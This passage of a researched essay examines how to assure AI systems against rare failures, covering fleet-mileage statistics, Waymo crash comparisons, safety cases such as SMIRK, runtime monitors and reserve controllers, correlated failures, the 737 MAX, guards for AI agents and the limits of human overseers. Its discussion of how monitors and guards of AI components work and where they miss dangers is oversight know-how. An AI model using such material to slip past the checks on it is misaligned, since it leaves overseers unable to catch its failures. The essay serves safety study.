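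Each death increases the distance the fleet must drive to support the same claim. After one death the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and after two to 6.3/n, so the fleet would need about 435 or 580 million miles. Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers, rather than no worse, takes many more miles. Kalra and Paddock found that if the fleet's death rate were truly 20% lower, 5 billion miles would give only an even chance of showing the difference, and 11 billion an 80% chance. For a 5% improvement, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles. They also warn that the human rate changes over time, since it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

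These estimates of billions of miles apply only to fleets slightly better than human drivers, though people often quote them as if they applied to any driverless car. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This makes little difference to the 5 billion mile estimate, because about 43 deaths would be expected over that distance. But for an 80% improvement, the same formula gives 78 million miles, which is less than even a perfect car would need. With exact probabilities, a fleet that much better has an 87% chance of being shown to be no worse than human drivers after about 580 million miles.

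### Why testing cannot reach the rarest failures

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before driverless taxis existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once every 10 billion hours on average. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

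Engineers could instead fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the trend. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They extended the trend line and found that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing faster than real time helps with a system that receives one input a month, which engineers could test in 16 days. It helps less with a flight control system, which receives ten or more inputs a second.

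Engineers also protect against failures by running several separately written programs and taking a vote on their outputs. The combined failure rate is tiny only if the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli point out that experiments cannot confirm this at such low rates. The AI weather models that were wrong about the same record-breaking events are a recent reason to take this objection seriously.

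*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion about testing in 1993. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Extremely reliable software may exist, but black-box testing cannot distinguish it from software that is merely good, so a company that claims one failure in a billion hours has to support the claim with other evidence, such as a safety case that draws on the design.

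Even the modest claims depend on three assumptions that rarely hold in full. The first is that the software stays the same, because miles driven by one version are evidence only about that version. Strictly, each update resets n to zero unless someone can show that the new version is at least as safe. The second is that the test conditions resemble future use. If a fleet has never driven in snow, its total mileage doesn't show how safely it drives in snow. The third is that the trials are independent, but millions of miles driven in Phoenix during a dry month are all easy for the same reason.

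In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list grants that such assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even when every mile counts as relevant was plainly too optimistic. It seems right to use 3/n this way, to reject weak claims rather than to confirm strong ones.

### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

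The 3/n rule takes into account only the miles a car has driven. Companies also carry out design reviews, track tests and simulations before putting a car on the road, and the mailing-list contributor argues that these should count too. Bayesian statistics can account for them. An assessor states how likely various failure rates seem beforehand (the prior) and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in.

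A full prior requires more opinions than most people can defend. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method that Littlewood, Strigini and others developed, asks only for the ones they can. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a fleet's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, and has no view on where the remaining 10% lies. The method considers every prior that fits this statement and keeps the least favourable result. In the worst case, a good fleet is exactly at a tenth of the human rate and a bad one is just above the human rate, where a clean record is least able to expose it. After n clean miles, the assessor's confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers is at least

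0.9e^(−nt) ÷ (0.9e^(−nt) + 0.1e^(−nb))

where b is the human death rate per mile and t is a tenth of it. This reaches 95% after 76 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who had started out only 50% sure would need 300 million.

Most of the saving therefore comes from the 90%, so the method is only as reliable as the evidence for that number. This serves accountability better than a vague assurance that the engineers were careful, because a named person has to commit to the number and a regulator can ask where it came from. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress that an assessment is conservative only relative to a particular claim and statistical model, since the prior that is worst for one claim may not be worst for another, and changing the model changes the answer.

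If an assessor is not quite sure that trials are independent, more clean trials can eventually reduce confidence in the system. In an example from *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), the guaranteed confidence rose at first as clean trials accumulated, then fell towards zero. This happens because a very long clean run also fits a system that fails often but has so far had a long spell of easy conditions, which is close to the real worry about rare conditions.

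A company can also make a weaker claim, covering only a short further period. If an assessor starts with no preference among failure rates and sees no failures over a period t, the chance of getting through another t without failure is only 50%, but the chance of getting through a further tenth of t is 91%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company uses this idea to expand its fleet in small steps, with each failure-free period supporting the next. This limits the harm while evidence is scarce. But if no blackout occurred during those periods, they provide little evidence about how the fleet would perform in one.

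### One failure and a poor log

The same August 2026 study examines how much the detail in a company's records matters. In its example, a monitor checks each manoeuvre the driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor fails if it stops a safe manoeuvre (a false alarm) or allows a dangerous one (a miss). The assessor begins 90% confident that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions. Failure-free operation then raises the assessor's confidence in a stated limit on the failure rate to 95%, after which the monitor fails once. The question is how many more failure-free decisions would restore the 95% confidence.

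Salako and Muhammad compared assessors with different information. After roughly 900 billion clean decisions and one failure, an assessor whose log recorded only that a failure had happened would ask for about 10 billion more clean decisions. An assessor who knew which kind of failure it was, and could show that neither of the two kinds was extremely unlikely even in a good monitor, would ask for about 10 trillion. If the assessor could not show that, no number of clean decisions would be enough, because in the worst case a good monitor almost never fails in that way, and a single such failure is overwhelming evidence that the monitor is bad.

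The assessor with the incomplete log used a method designed to be cautious but still required a thousand times too little evidence. The log's level of detail made no difference when no failures had occurred. For incomplete logs, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible division of the failures into false alarms and misses, then using the lowest confidence.

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet linked them to crashes per mile. The study also assumes that someone has labelled each decision correctly, which is hard when the monitor intervenes. If the car brakes and nothing happens, engineers have to simulate what would have happened had it not braked. Whatever the exact figures, a company that logs failures without recording their type may later be unable to say accurately how far it has recovered from one.

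### Near misses, simulation and extrapolation

Another approach is to count something more frequent than the failure itself. Kalra and Paddock's figures imply about 70 reported injuries for every death on American roads. If that ratio also held for driverless cars, researchers could estimate deaths from injuries after a small fraction of the miles needed to estimate them directly. Hard braking and near misses are even more frequent than injuries.

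The ratio of deaths to injuries is the weak point, because driverless cars do not crash in the same ways as human drivers. According to Smart Cities Dive, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found that Waymo's taxis ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often. A fleet with such a different mix of crashes may well have more or fewer deaths per injury. Near misses are most useful when they are clearly linked to harm, as when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses.

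Simulation can produce dangerous events on demand. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in a million. A simulator can make this happen on one trip in a hundred, and engineers then correct for the higher rate by counting each resulting crash as 1/10,000 of a crash. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the simulated traffic around a car to behave dangerously at critical moments and skipped the uneventful driving in between. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

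At the upper end of that range, 275 million miles shrink to a few thousand. But the correction depends on knowing how often the dangerous event really occurs. If engineers assume that drivers cut in on one trip in a million, and the real rate is one in 100,000, the estimated number of crashes from this cause will be ten times too low, however many simulations they run. A simulator also leaves out any hazard its builders didn't think of. It can make a known hazard appear 10,000 times as often, but it can't produce the two workers carrying a mirror across the road if nobody has included mirrors.

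A developer may test a language model on thousands of requests before release, but users then send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) used a technique that engineers use to estimate hundred-year floods from a few decades of river levels. For each test request, they estimated the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful answer, even when that probability was tiny. They then tracked how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added requests. Extreme-value theory predicts a regular pattern in that growth, so they could extrapolate it to a much larger number of requests. Their forecasts remained useful for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

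This method goes further than 3/n because it also uses information from requests that did not produce a failure, but it needs later requests to come from the same source as the test requests. A flood estimate no longer holds if somebody builds a dam upstream, and a forecast from ordinary requests can fail in the same way when users discover a new way to trick the model. The method therefore suits rare cases within normal operation much better than abnormal conditions.

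### What the robotaxi figures can support

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that American companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the other companies' crash rates, so in practice all public claims about robotaxi crash rates are about Waymo.

Waymo reports on its safety data page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes on surface streets in five areas (Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area) with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance there. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published.

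| Crashes with | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 440 | About 80 | 82% fewer |
| A serious injury or a death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% fewer |

Waymo produced the comparison, but outsiders can check much of it. The crash data come from mandatory reports to the federal regulator, anyone can download them, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method. The injury figures for human drivers include an upward correction for unreported crashes, based on a national estimate that may not suit each city.

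IIHS made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It excluded duplicates and trivial scrapes and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, or 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco the reduction was only 35%, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, although the sample there was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures do not contradict each other, because they measure different things over different years and Waymo also adjusts the human rate for the parts of the city where its cars drive most. But the gap between them shows how much the size of the benefit depends on what is counted.

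Together these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average human drivers do on the streets where they operate. Even the serious-injury result is unlikely to be due to chance alone, because three crashes were observed, with a 95% upper limit of about eight, against 58 expected.

The figures do not extend to places and conditions outside the comparison. Analysts caution that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). On its page, Waymo excludes freeways, where it says it has driven few miles so far, and notes that its cities get no appreciable snow. It also pools the miles from every software release since the service began, because splitting them would weaken the statistics. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's overall record but less helpful for judging whether a recent update is safe. For that,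 Waymo refers to its internal release process and its safety case.

A claim about deaths needs more evidence than Waymo's fleet has provided. The fleet has driven 271.3 million miles, close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only if nobody died, and Waymo does not publish deaths separately. At the 2013 national rate, about three deaths would be expected over this distance. With no deaths, the upper limit on the fleet's death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. With three, it would be 2.9. Waymo itself says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

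It offers two other arguments. Its cars eliminate speeding, drunk driving and distraction, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. And when its researchers simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These arguments make it likely that the cars would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause, but they provide little evidence about deaths that only a driverless car would cause, because crashes involving only human drivers include no such deaths.

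This gap may close fairly soon. Waymo (2026) reported a total of just over 220 million miles at the end of March, about 50 million more than three months earlier. If the fleet keeps up that pace, it will reach 580 million around the end of 2027, enough for a fair test if its true death rate is 80% below the human one. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. Their warning that nobody could collect enough miles before putting cars into service has held up, but there may soon be enough miles to judge the overall rate of road deaths after the cars are in service.

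Driving more miles will add little evidence about how self-driving cars perform in citywide emergencies. A single event such as the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 barely changes a rate per mile, and some of the harm would not be counted. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched a Waymo vehicle, so it could miss the harm caused when a stalled taxi delays an ambulance.

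Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, welcomed the IIHS study because he thinks people should judge these cars on data from millions of miles rather than on "a single viral video" or an isolated incident. He is right about everyday driving, but an isolated incident may be most of the evidence there is about a blackout, and a company that dismisses it as an anecdote has almost nothing to put in its place. The company could collect more evidence by running drills, such as sending its remote staff a thousand requests at once. Ten drills without a failure would still leave an upper limit of 26% on the chance of failing the next, and a drill cannot reproduce how other drivers behave at dark junctions, but it would test the part of the system that failed in San Francisco.

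## Assurance for systems that are known to make mistakes

When nobody can collect enough miles to show that a failure is rare, a company has to base its safety argument on how it built the system. The aim is assurance, meaning confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that the system will do no more than a stated amount of harm. Such an argument can hold even if the AI component makes mistakes. For example, a car whose pedestrian detector misses one person in a thousand may still be acceptably safe if someone can show that another part of the car will stop it on most of those occasions.

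### From tolerable harm to a failure rate

The argument starts with someone choosing how much harm is tolerable. In civil aviation, a failure that prevents a safe landing has to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the whole life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put that life at up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which is the basis for the target of about one critical failure in a billion hours.

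Driverless cars have no agreed safety target. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept one death per billion miles, even though that is about a tenth of the rate for human drivers. They quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, who said that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although about 3,200 people were dying on German roads each year. They conclude that the target should be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. They may be right about how the public would react, but a regulator who adopted this target would keep out cars that could prevent most road deaths.

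*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) suggests three sources for a tolerable level: the performance of whatever the new system replaces, existing standards, and the judgement of people who know the setting.

Suppose a regulator settles on one death per billion miles, and the company allots a tenth of that to failures to see a pedestrian. Suppose also that someone steps into the car's path once in 10,000 miles, and that one in ten of the people the car fails to see will die. The share of these encounters in which the whole car may fail to react is then

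(1 ÷ 10 billion) ÷ (1/10,000 × 1/10) = 1 in 100,000

If a separate emergency brake stops for 99 of every 100 people the detector misses, the detector's permitted miss rate is one person in 1,000. If the brake stops for only 90, the permitted rate falls to one in 10,000.

Anyone can dispute each of these numbers separately, which makes the argument useful to a forum. The 99% is the most doubtful, because the true figure may be lower on foggy nights, when the detector is most likely to need help. The units also matter, because a detector processes ten or more images a second, and missing a person in one image is different from missing them altogether.

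A person can also catch some of the system's errors. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers who plan to count on this to allow first for automation bias, people's tendency to rely too readily on a machine.

### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

The American standard UL 4600, which the safety organisation UL first published in 2020, calls for a safety case covering the whole of a driverless vehicle. It gives long lists of hazards and pitfalls, and the developer has to address each one or explain why it does not apply. It sets no maximum failure rate and prescribes no particular test. An independent assessor then checks the case. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken while the vehicle is in use that show when a claim in the case is false. If a company claims that its cars stop for school buses, each failure to stop for one counts against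 the claim, and someone has to reopen that part of the case.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers only the machine-learning component. It has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it, and installing it in the wider system. At the end of each stage, the developer writes the corresponding part of the safety argument.

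*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) uses AMLAS to present a complete safety case for a component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, an AI detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data. If the object passes both tests and a simple plausibility check, the car brakes as hard as it can.

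The main claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in a narrowly defined setting: a country road on a clear day, at up to 70 kilometres an hour, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

At a workshop, Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking unnecessarily. Missing a pedestrian is more likely to kill, but the driver can still brake. Nobody can counteract sudden unnecessary braking, so the team also set a strict limit on false detections. The 93% accuracy requirement has a weaker basis, because the team took it from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that it worked in their simulator, without deriving it from a tolerable number of deaths.

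The evidence comes from tests of the model and of the whole system, SMIRK. Each simulated pedestrian appeared in only one of three sets of images, used for development, internal testing and final verification. Engineers who had not helped develop the model ran the final tests on 208,884 images. The team also ran SMIRK through 38 scenarios. It braked in all 25 that involved a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started no more than 20 metres away. SMIRK never braked in the remaining 13, which involved cones, cubes and other shapes.

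The case also records doubts about the detector and its tests. The detector did worse on partly hidden pedestrians and on distant children. The simulated radar gave every pedestrian the same signature, and the simulated scenery hardly varied, so the tests included few of the objects that might fool a detector on a real road. Even for this narrow setting, AMLAS required 34 pieces of documentation.

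Borg and colleagues also report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. To keep the project going, the team largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what. This does little harm in a research demonstration, but a company selling cars would have a stronger motive to do the same. A regulator reading the safety case then couldn't tell who was prepared to answer for each claim.

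### Inputs the detector has never seen

SMIRK's second network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It does this well for images like those it trained on and badly for others, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Above a set threshold, SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake. The effect on the verification images was mixed:

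| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Pedestrians correctly detected, within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |

The check brought false detections within the limit, but misses rose about 18-fold. In the published counts, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were images of adult men, and the only adult man in the verification set was a construction worker. The men in the training images wore casual or business clothes. All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres, where the worker appeared in about 30,700 images, so the check rejected roughly 8% of those images. It rejected a woman in business clothes only 13 times. The worker's 8% exceeds the 7% limit, but the system passed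 because the team applied the limit to all pedestrians together.

Once SMIRK rejects an object, it also treats that object as unfamiliar for the rest of the encounter, so a single bad image of the worker could prevent the car from braking for him. The car braked in all four main scenarios that included him, but four scenarios are too few to rule out this failure.

Rejecting an unfamiliar object is tolerable in SMIRK because a human is driving. A driverless taxi would need to slow down for objects it did not recognise, because ignoring them would be dangerous.

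The check was also so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for anything within 10 metres. When the team gave it the whole image, it could detect nightfall or heavy fog but not a strange object on the road. When they gave it only the area around the object, it could reject the object but had no information about the wider scene. SMIRK's testers tried only basic shapes as strange objects, so their results are little evidence of how the check would treat two workers carrying a mirror.

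An AI system can also abstain, which means it returns no answer when it is unsure. Suppose a scan reader makes 100 errors in 10,000 scans, and 60 of them are among the 500 scans it is least sure about. If it passes those 500 to a radiologist, it makes 40 errors in the remaining 9,500, a rate of about 0.4% instead of 1%. It makes those 40 errors confidently, and it may make more like them in unfamiliar conditions, as the weather models did with strong cyclones when their training data had none.

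### A simple controller in reserve

Another approach makes safety depend as little as possible on the AI component. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system while a simple, verified one stands by. A switching module monitors the system's state and switches control to the simple controller while recovery is still possible.

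A car moving at 15 metres a second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. If the module checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 1.5 metres between checks, so the module has to act while at least 20.25 metres remain. Beyond that distance, the complex controller can issue any command. Its errors affect how often the car brakes hard, but they can't cause a collision with the obstacle ahead, provided that the brakes work and the module locates the obstacle correctly.

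A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches an AI component in use and triggers a fallback when a limit is crossed. Any such monitor is limited by the need to know where obstacles are. Bloomfield and Rushby give a favourable example in which a drone must stay within a set block of airspace. Conventional navigation equipment can detect when the drone is about to leave, so the monitor needs no AI. In a self-driving car, a monitor may check each planned manoeuvre against a map of nearby objects that the AI itself has produced. If the AI has failed to detect a pedestrian, she is missing from the map and the monitor approves the manoeuvre.

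A simple radar that brakes for anything in front avoids this problem, but it may brake hard for a cardboard box. Tests by the American Automobile Association also found that current emergency brakes gave no protection against sideways collisions at junctions.

Bloomfield and Rushby look to nuclear plants, which have three layers of protection. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in when the plant approaches the edge of safe operation, and a fully assured shutdown system is the last resort. Similarly, a car could have an AI driver, a second AI system that watches for danger, and a simple emergency brake. The second AI system would only have to be reliable enough to keep emergency braking tolerably rare, not to guarantee safety.

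The proposal follows a principle from older safety engineering that engineers should understand almost completely how a critical component works. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so Bloomfield and Rushby argue that safety should depend on other components. Methods such as AMLAS try instead to build confidence in the network. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many systems need some of both approaches, but they don't think evidence about the network can yet support the strongest claims.

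Their position is convincing where the dangerous state is easy to define and a simple sensor can detect it. They acknowledge that city driving is harder, and point to San Francisco's reports of dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews, often without a collision that a brake could have prevented. During a blackout, a reserve controller that stops the car may even cause the obstruction. A simple brake still makes accountability easier, because a company can explain to a regulator why it works, whereas for a neural network the company can mostly report how often it has worked.

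### Channels that fail together

Two imperfect components can sometimes do the work of one very good one. Suppose each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands, and harm follows only if both fail. If their failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. Engineers write the failure rate of one channel as p and the shared fraction as β:

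chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081

The probability that both channels fail is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if their failures were independent. A third channel would barely help if the same cause disabled it too.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. The programs were reliable, and six never failed, but two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as independence would predict.

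This can happen even when programmers do not copy one another. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and each channel fails in a tenth of those and in no others. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 situations overall, but both fail together in a hundredth of the hard ones, or once in 10,000 situations.

Critics objected that students working from a single specification did not represent industry. The experiment still shows that separate development is not enough to justify multiplying the failure rates. It does not show how much overlap to expect between professional teams, or that diversity is useless. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but, like Butler and Finelli, they see no feasible way to demonstrate independence.

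Using sensors that work on different physical principles removes some shared causes of failure, since glare that blinds a camera does not affect radar. But combining their results can introduce a new failure. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never correctly predicted her path.

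Multiplying the component figures also understates the risk when those figures are optimistic. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* that organisations often take low failure rates from manufacturers, assume proper maintenance, and then ignore the resulting risk as too small to matter.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and its pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The aircraft had a flight-control function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS was ordinary software, not AI. In each crash, a single faulty sensor triggered it repeatedly.

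Boeing claimed that an unwanted nose-down push from MCAS would not be catastrophic, because pilots would recognise it within a few seconds and correct it with a procedure they already knew. Its evidence was simulator sessions in which test pilots dealt with such a push. On the basis of this claim, Boeing accepted a design in which one faulty sensor could activate MCAS.

The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that those sessions had left out the sensor failure itself. In the real flights, the failure also shook the pilot's control column and set off several other warnings, and the crews had to interpret them all at once. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the first crew had never heard of it. They countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken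 more than ten seconds to respond in an early simulator session and had judged the result catastrophic, so the company had evidence against its assumption years before the crashes.

Boeing also changed the function during development. The Seattle Times reported that Boeing's safety assessment for the regulator described a function that could move the tail surface by 0.6 degrees at a time, while the finished version could move it by 2.5 degrees. Kroll and colleagues report that the company argued that a similar function had worked well on a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways.

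According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), the 737 MAX fits a wider pattern in which no accident of a modern airliner has come from software that failed to meet its specification. The failures came earlier, when engineers had to check that the safety requirements dealt with every hazard. Much AI testing looks instead for failures to meet the specification. AMLAS, too, explicitly assumes that the component already has the right requirements, and leaves proof of this to the safety case for the whole system.

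SMIRK's safety case has an assumption much like Boeing's. The team rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can brake. More test images cannot show whether a driver who is used to automatic braking would brake in time.

### Do safety cases mislead the people who write them?

Leveson, who ran the experiment with Knight, later became a prominent critic of safety cases. She argued in 2011 that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest, which is confirmation bias. She thinks they should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe. The wording used to promote safety cases gives her some support, because it describes what an advocate would want. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a web page about the York method, offers "a compelling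 and detailed safety case".

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had treated the work largely as paperwork. They missed a serious fire hazard that a careful analysis would have found.

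SMIRK is a milder example. One requirement is that the detector misses the pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of runs of five images, but Borg and colleagues apply a limit of 3% in their results. With the check for unfamiliar inputs switched on, the detector missed the pedestrian more than once in 2.3% of runs, which meets the 3% limit but not the required 1%. This may be only a mistake, but it favours the conclusion in the paper's title.

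Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and concentrate them on risks, and he suggested calling them "risk cases". Bloomfield and Rushby's answer is a stricter method, Assurance 2.0. Authors and reviewers look for reasons why each claim might be false and must deal with every one before they accept the conclusion. UL 4600 relies on an independent assessor and on measurements taken in use.

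These replies reduce the problem if the person looking for faults gains something by finding them, but an assessor whom the company chooses and pays may not. Publication is a stronger safeguard. Outsiders can find the mismatch in SMIRK's limits and the trouble with the construction worker only because the team published its requirements and counts. Companies seldom publish a full safety case. Leveson's objection also applies to most of the alternatives, because a company can do a hazard analysis just as complacently. At least a written case commits the company to particular claims, so a court can later ask who believed that pilots would react in time, and why.

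### AI agents in critical systems

The same problems are harder to solve with AI agents, which plan a task, use software tools and take a series of actions with little supervision. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) reviews proposals and early uses in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. An agent's errors can build up, and some of its actions can't be undone. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and nothing corrects its mistakes, it completes a 50-step task without error only about 60% of the time.

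Al-Refai and colleagues found the same gaps in all four fields. Developers cannot guarantee safe behaviour when conditions change or someone attacks the system. They have no standard way to evaluate trustworthiness, rarely combine formal verification with runtime monitoring, and provide inadequate human oversight.

Some of these agents may be easier to guard than a car, because the guard does not always need AI to perceive the world. If an agent proposes to reroute power, conventional software can calculate whether any line would overload and, if so, refuse the instruction. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argue that it doesn't matter how an AI arrived at a plan or design if an independent check can establish that it is acceptable. The guard still depends on correct readings from the grid, and it will miss any danger that its designers left out of the calculation.

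Safeguards inside the model do not provide the same independence. In their December 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby criticised AI companies' safety frameworks for relying on adjustments to the model, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. Kroll and colleagues are sceptical even of separate filters and guardrails, which they think often improve how a component functions without making the whole system safe, while passing responsibility to front-line developers and users. A power company that installed a guard would therefore still have to show what its staff would do after the guard refused an instruction.

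Al-Refai and colleagues want a shared framework modelled on the graded certification used for aircraft and cars, in which the required evidence increases with the harm a component could do. An agent that drafts a switching plan for an engineer would need less evidence than one that operates the circuit breakers itself. If the company later let the drafting agent carry out its own plans, it would have to seek a higher grade and produce new evidence, even if the software had not changed.

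## Whether a human overseer can catch rare failures

Many safety arguments for AI rely on a human overseer, a person charged with noticing and correcting a system's errors while it is in use. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver is supposed to brake, and if a guard refuses an AI agent's instruction, an engineer has to decide what happens next. An overseer might catch failures that nobody listed in advance, which is partly why the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But an overseer who catches most common errors may catch a much smaller share of rare ones.

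### What an overseer needs

To correct an error, an overseer has to know what the system should be doing and how it tends to fail. She also has to be paying attention when the error occurs and have enough time to act. She needs a means of intervening, such as a brake pedal, and the authority to use it without asking permission or fearing for her job.

An overseer who lacks just one of these can fail. The crew of the first 737 MAX to crash were paying attention and had working controls, but Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed. The Waymo agent in Michigan could have kept the car waiting behind the school bus, but misjudged whether the bus's signals were active. The hospital committee that switched off the sepsis model had everything it needed, including days to decide, whereas a safety driver may have two seconds.

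The employer determines most of these conditions. It trains the overseer, designs the controls and sets the length of the shift. Even attention, the one condition that seems to depend on the overseer alone, depends heavily on the job.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why human overseers can miss rare failures. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, which tend to be the hardest, to people. The operator's main job becomes watching a process that rarely goes wrong. Bainbridge cited research in which even motivated people could not keep their attention on something for more than about half an hour when very little happened.

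When the automation fails, the operator has to take over a process that is already in an abnormal state, using skills that have faded from lack of use. She therefore needs more skill than an operator who runs the plant by hand, but gets less practice. Improving the automation makes this worse, because failures become rarer. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

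She also argued that if a company uses a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, the person overseeing it cannot check each decision by making it again. The overseer can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A forecaster reviewing the output of the AI weather models trained without examples of strong cyclones would have seen a plausible forecast of a weaker storm.

There is some recent evidence that skills fade in this way. In *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse*, Rogelberg (2025) reported that endoscopists' detection rate in colonoscopies without AI was lower after they had worked with it than before. The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them, but the result is what Bainbridge would have expected.

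### How often people miss what they do not expect

Airline pilots are a favourable test of human oversight, since they train for emergencies. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 studies in which pilots in realistic simulators met an unexpected event, such as another aircraft on the runway or a warning light. On average, the pilots missed 32% of the events.

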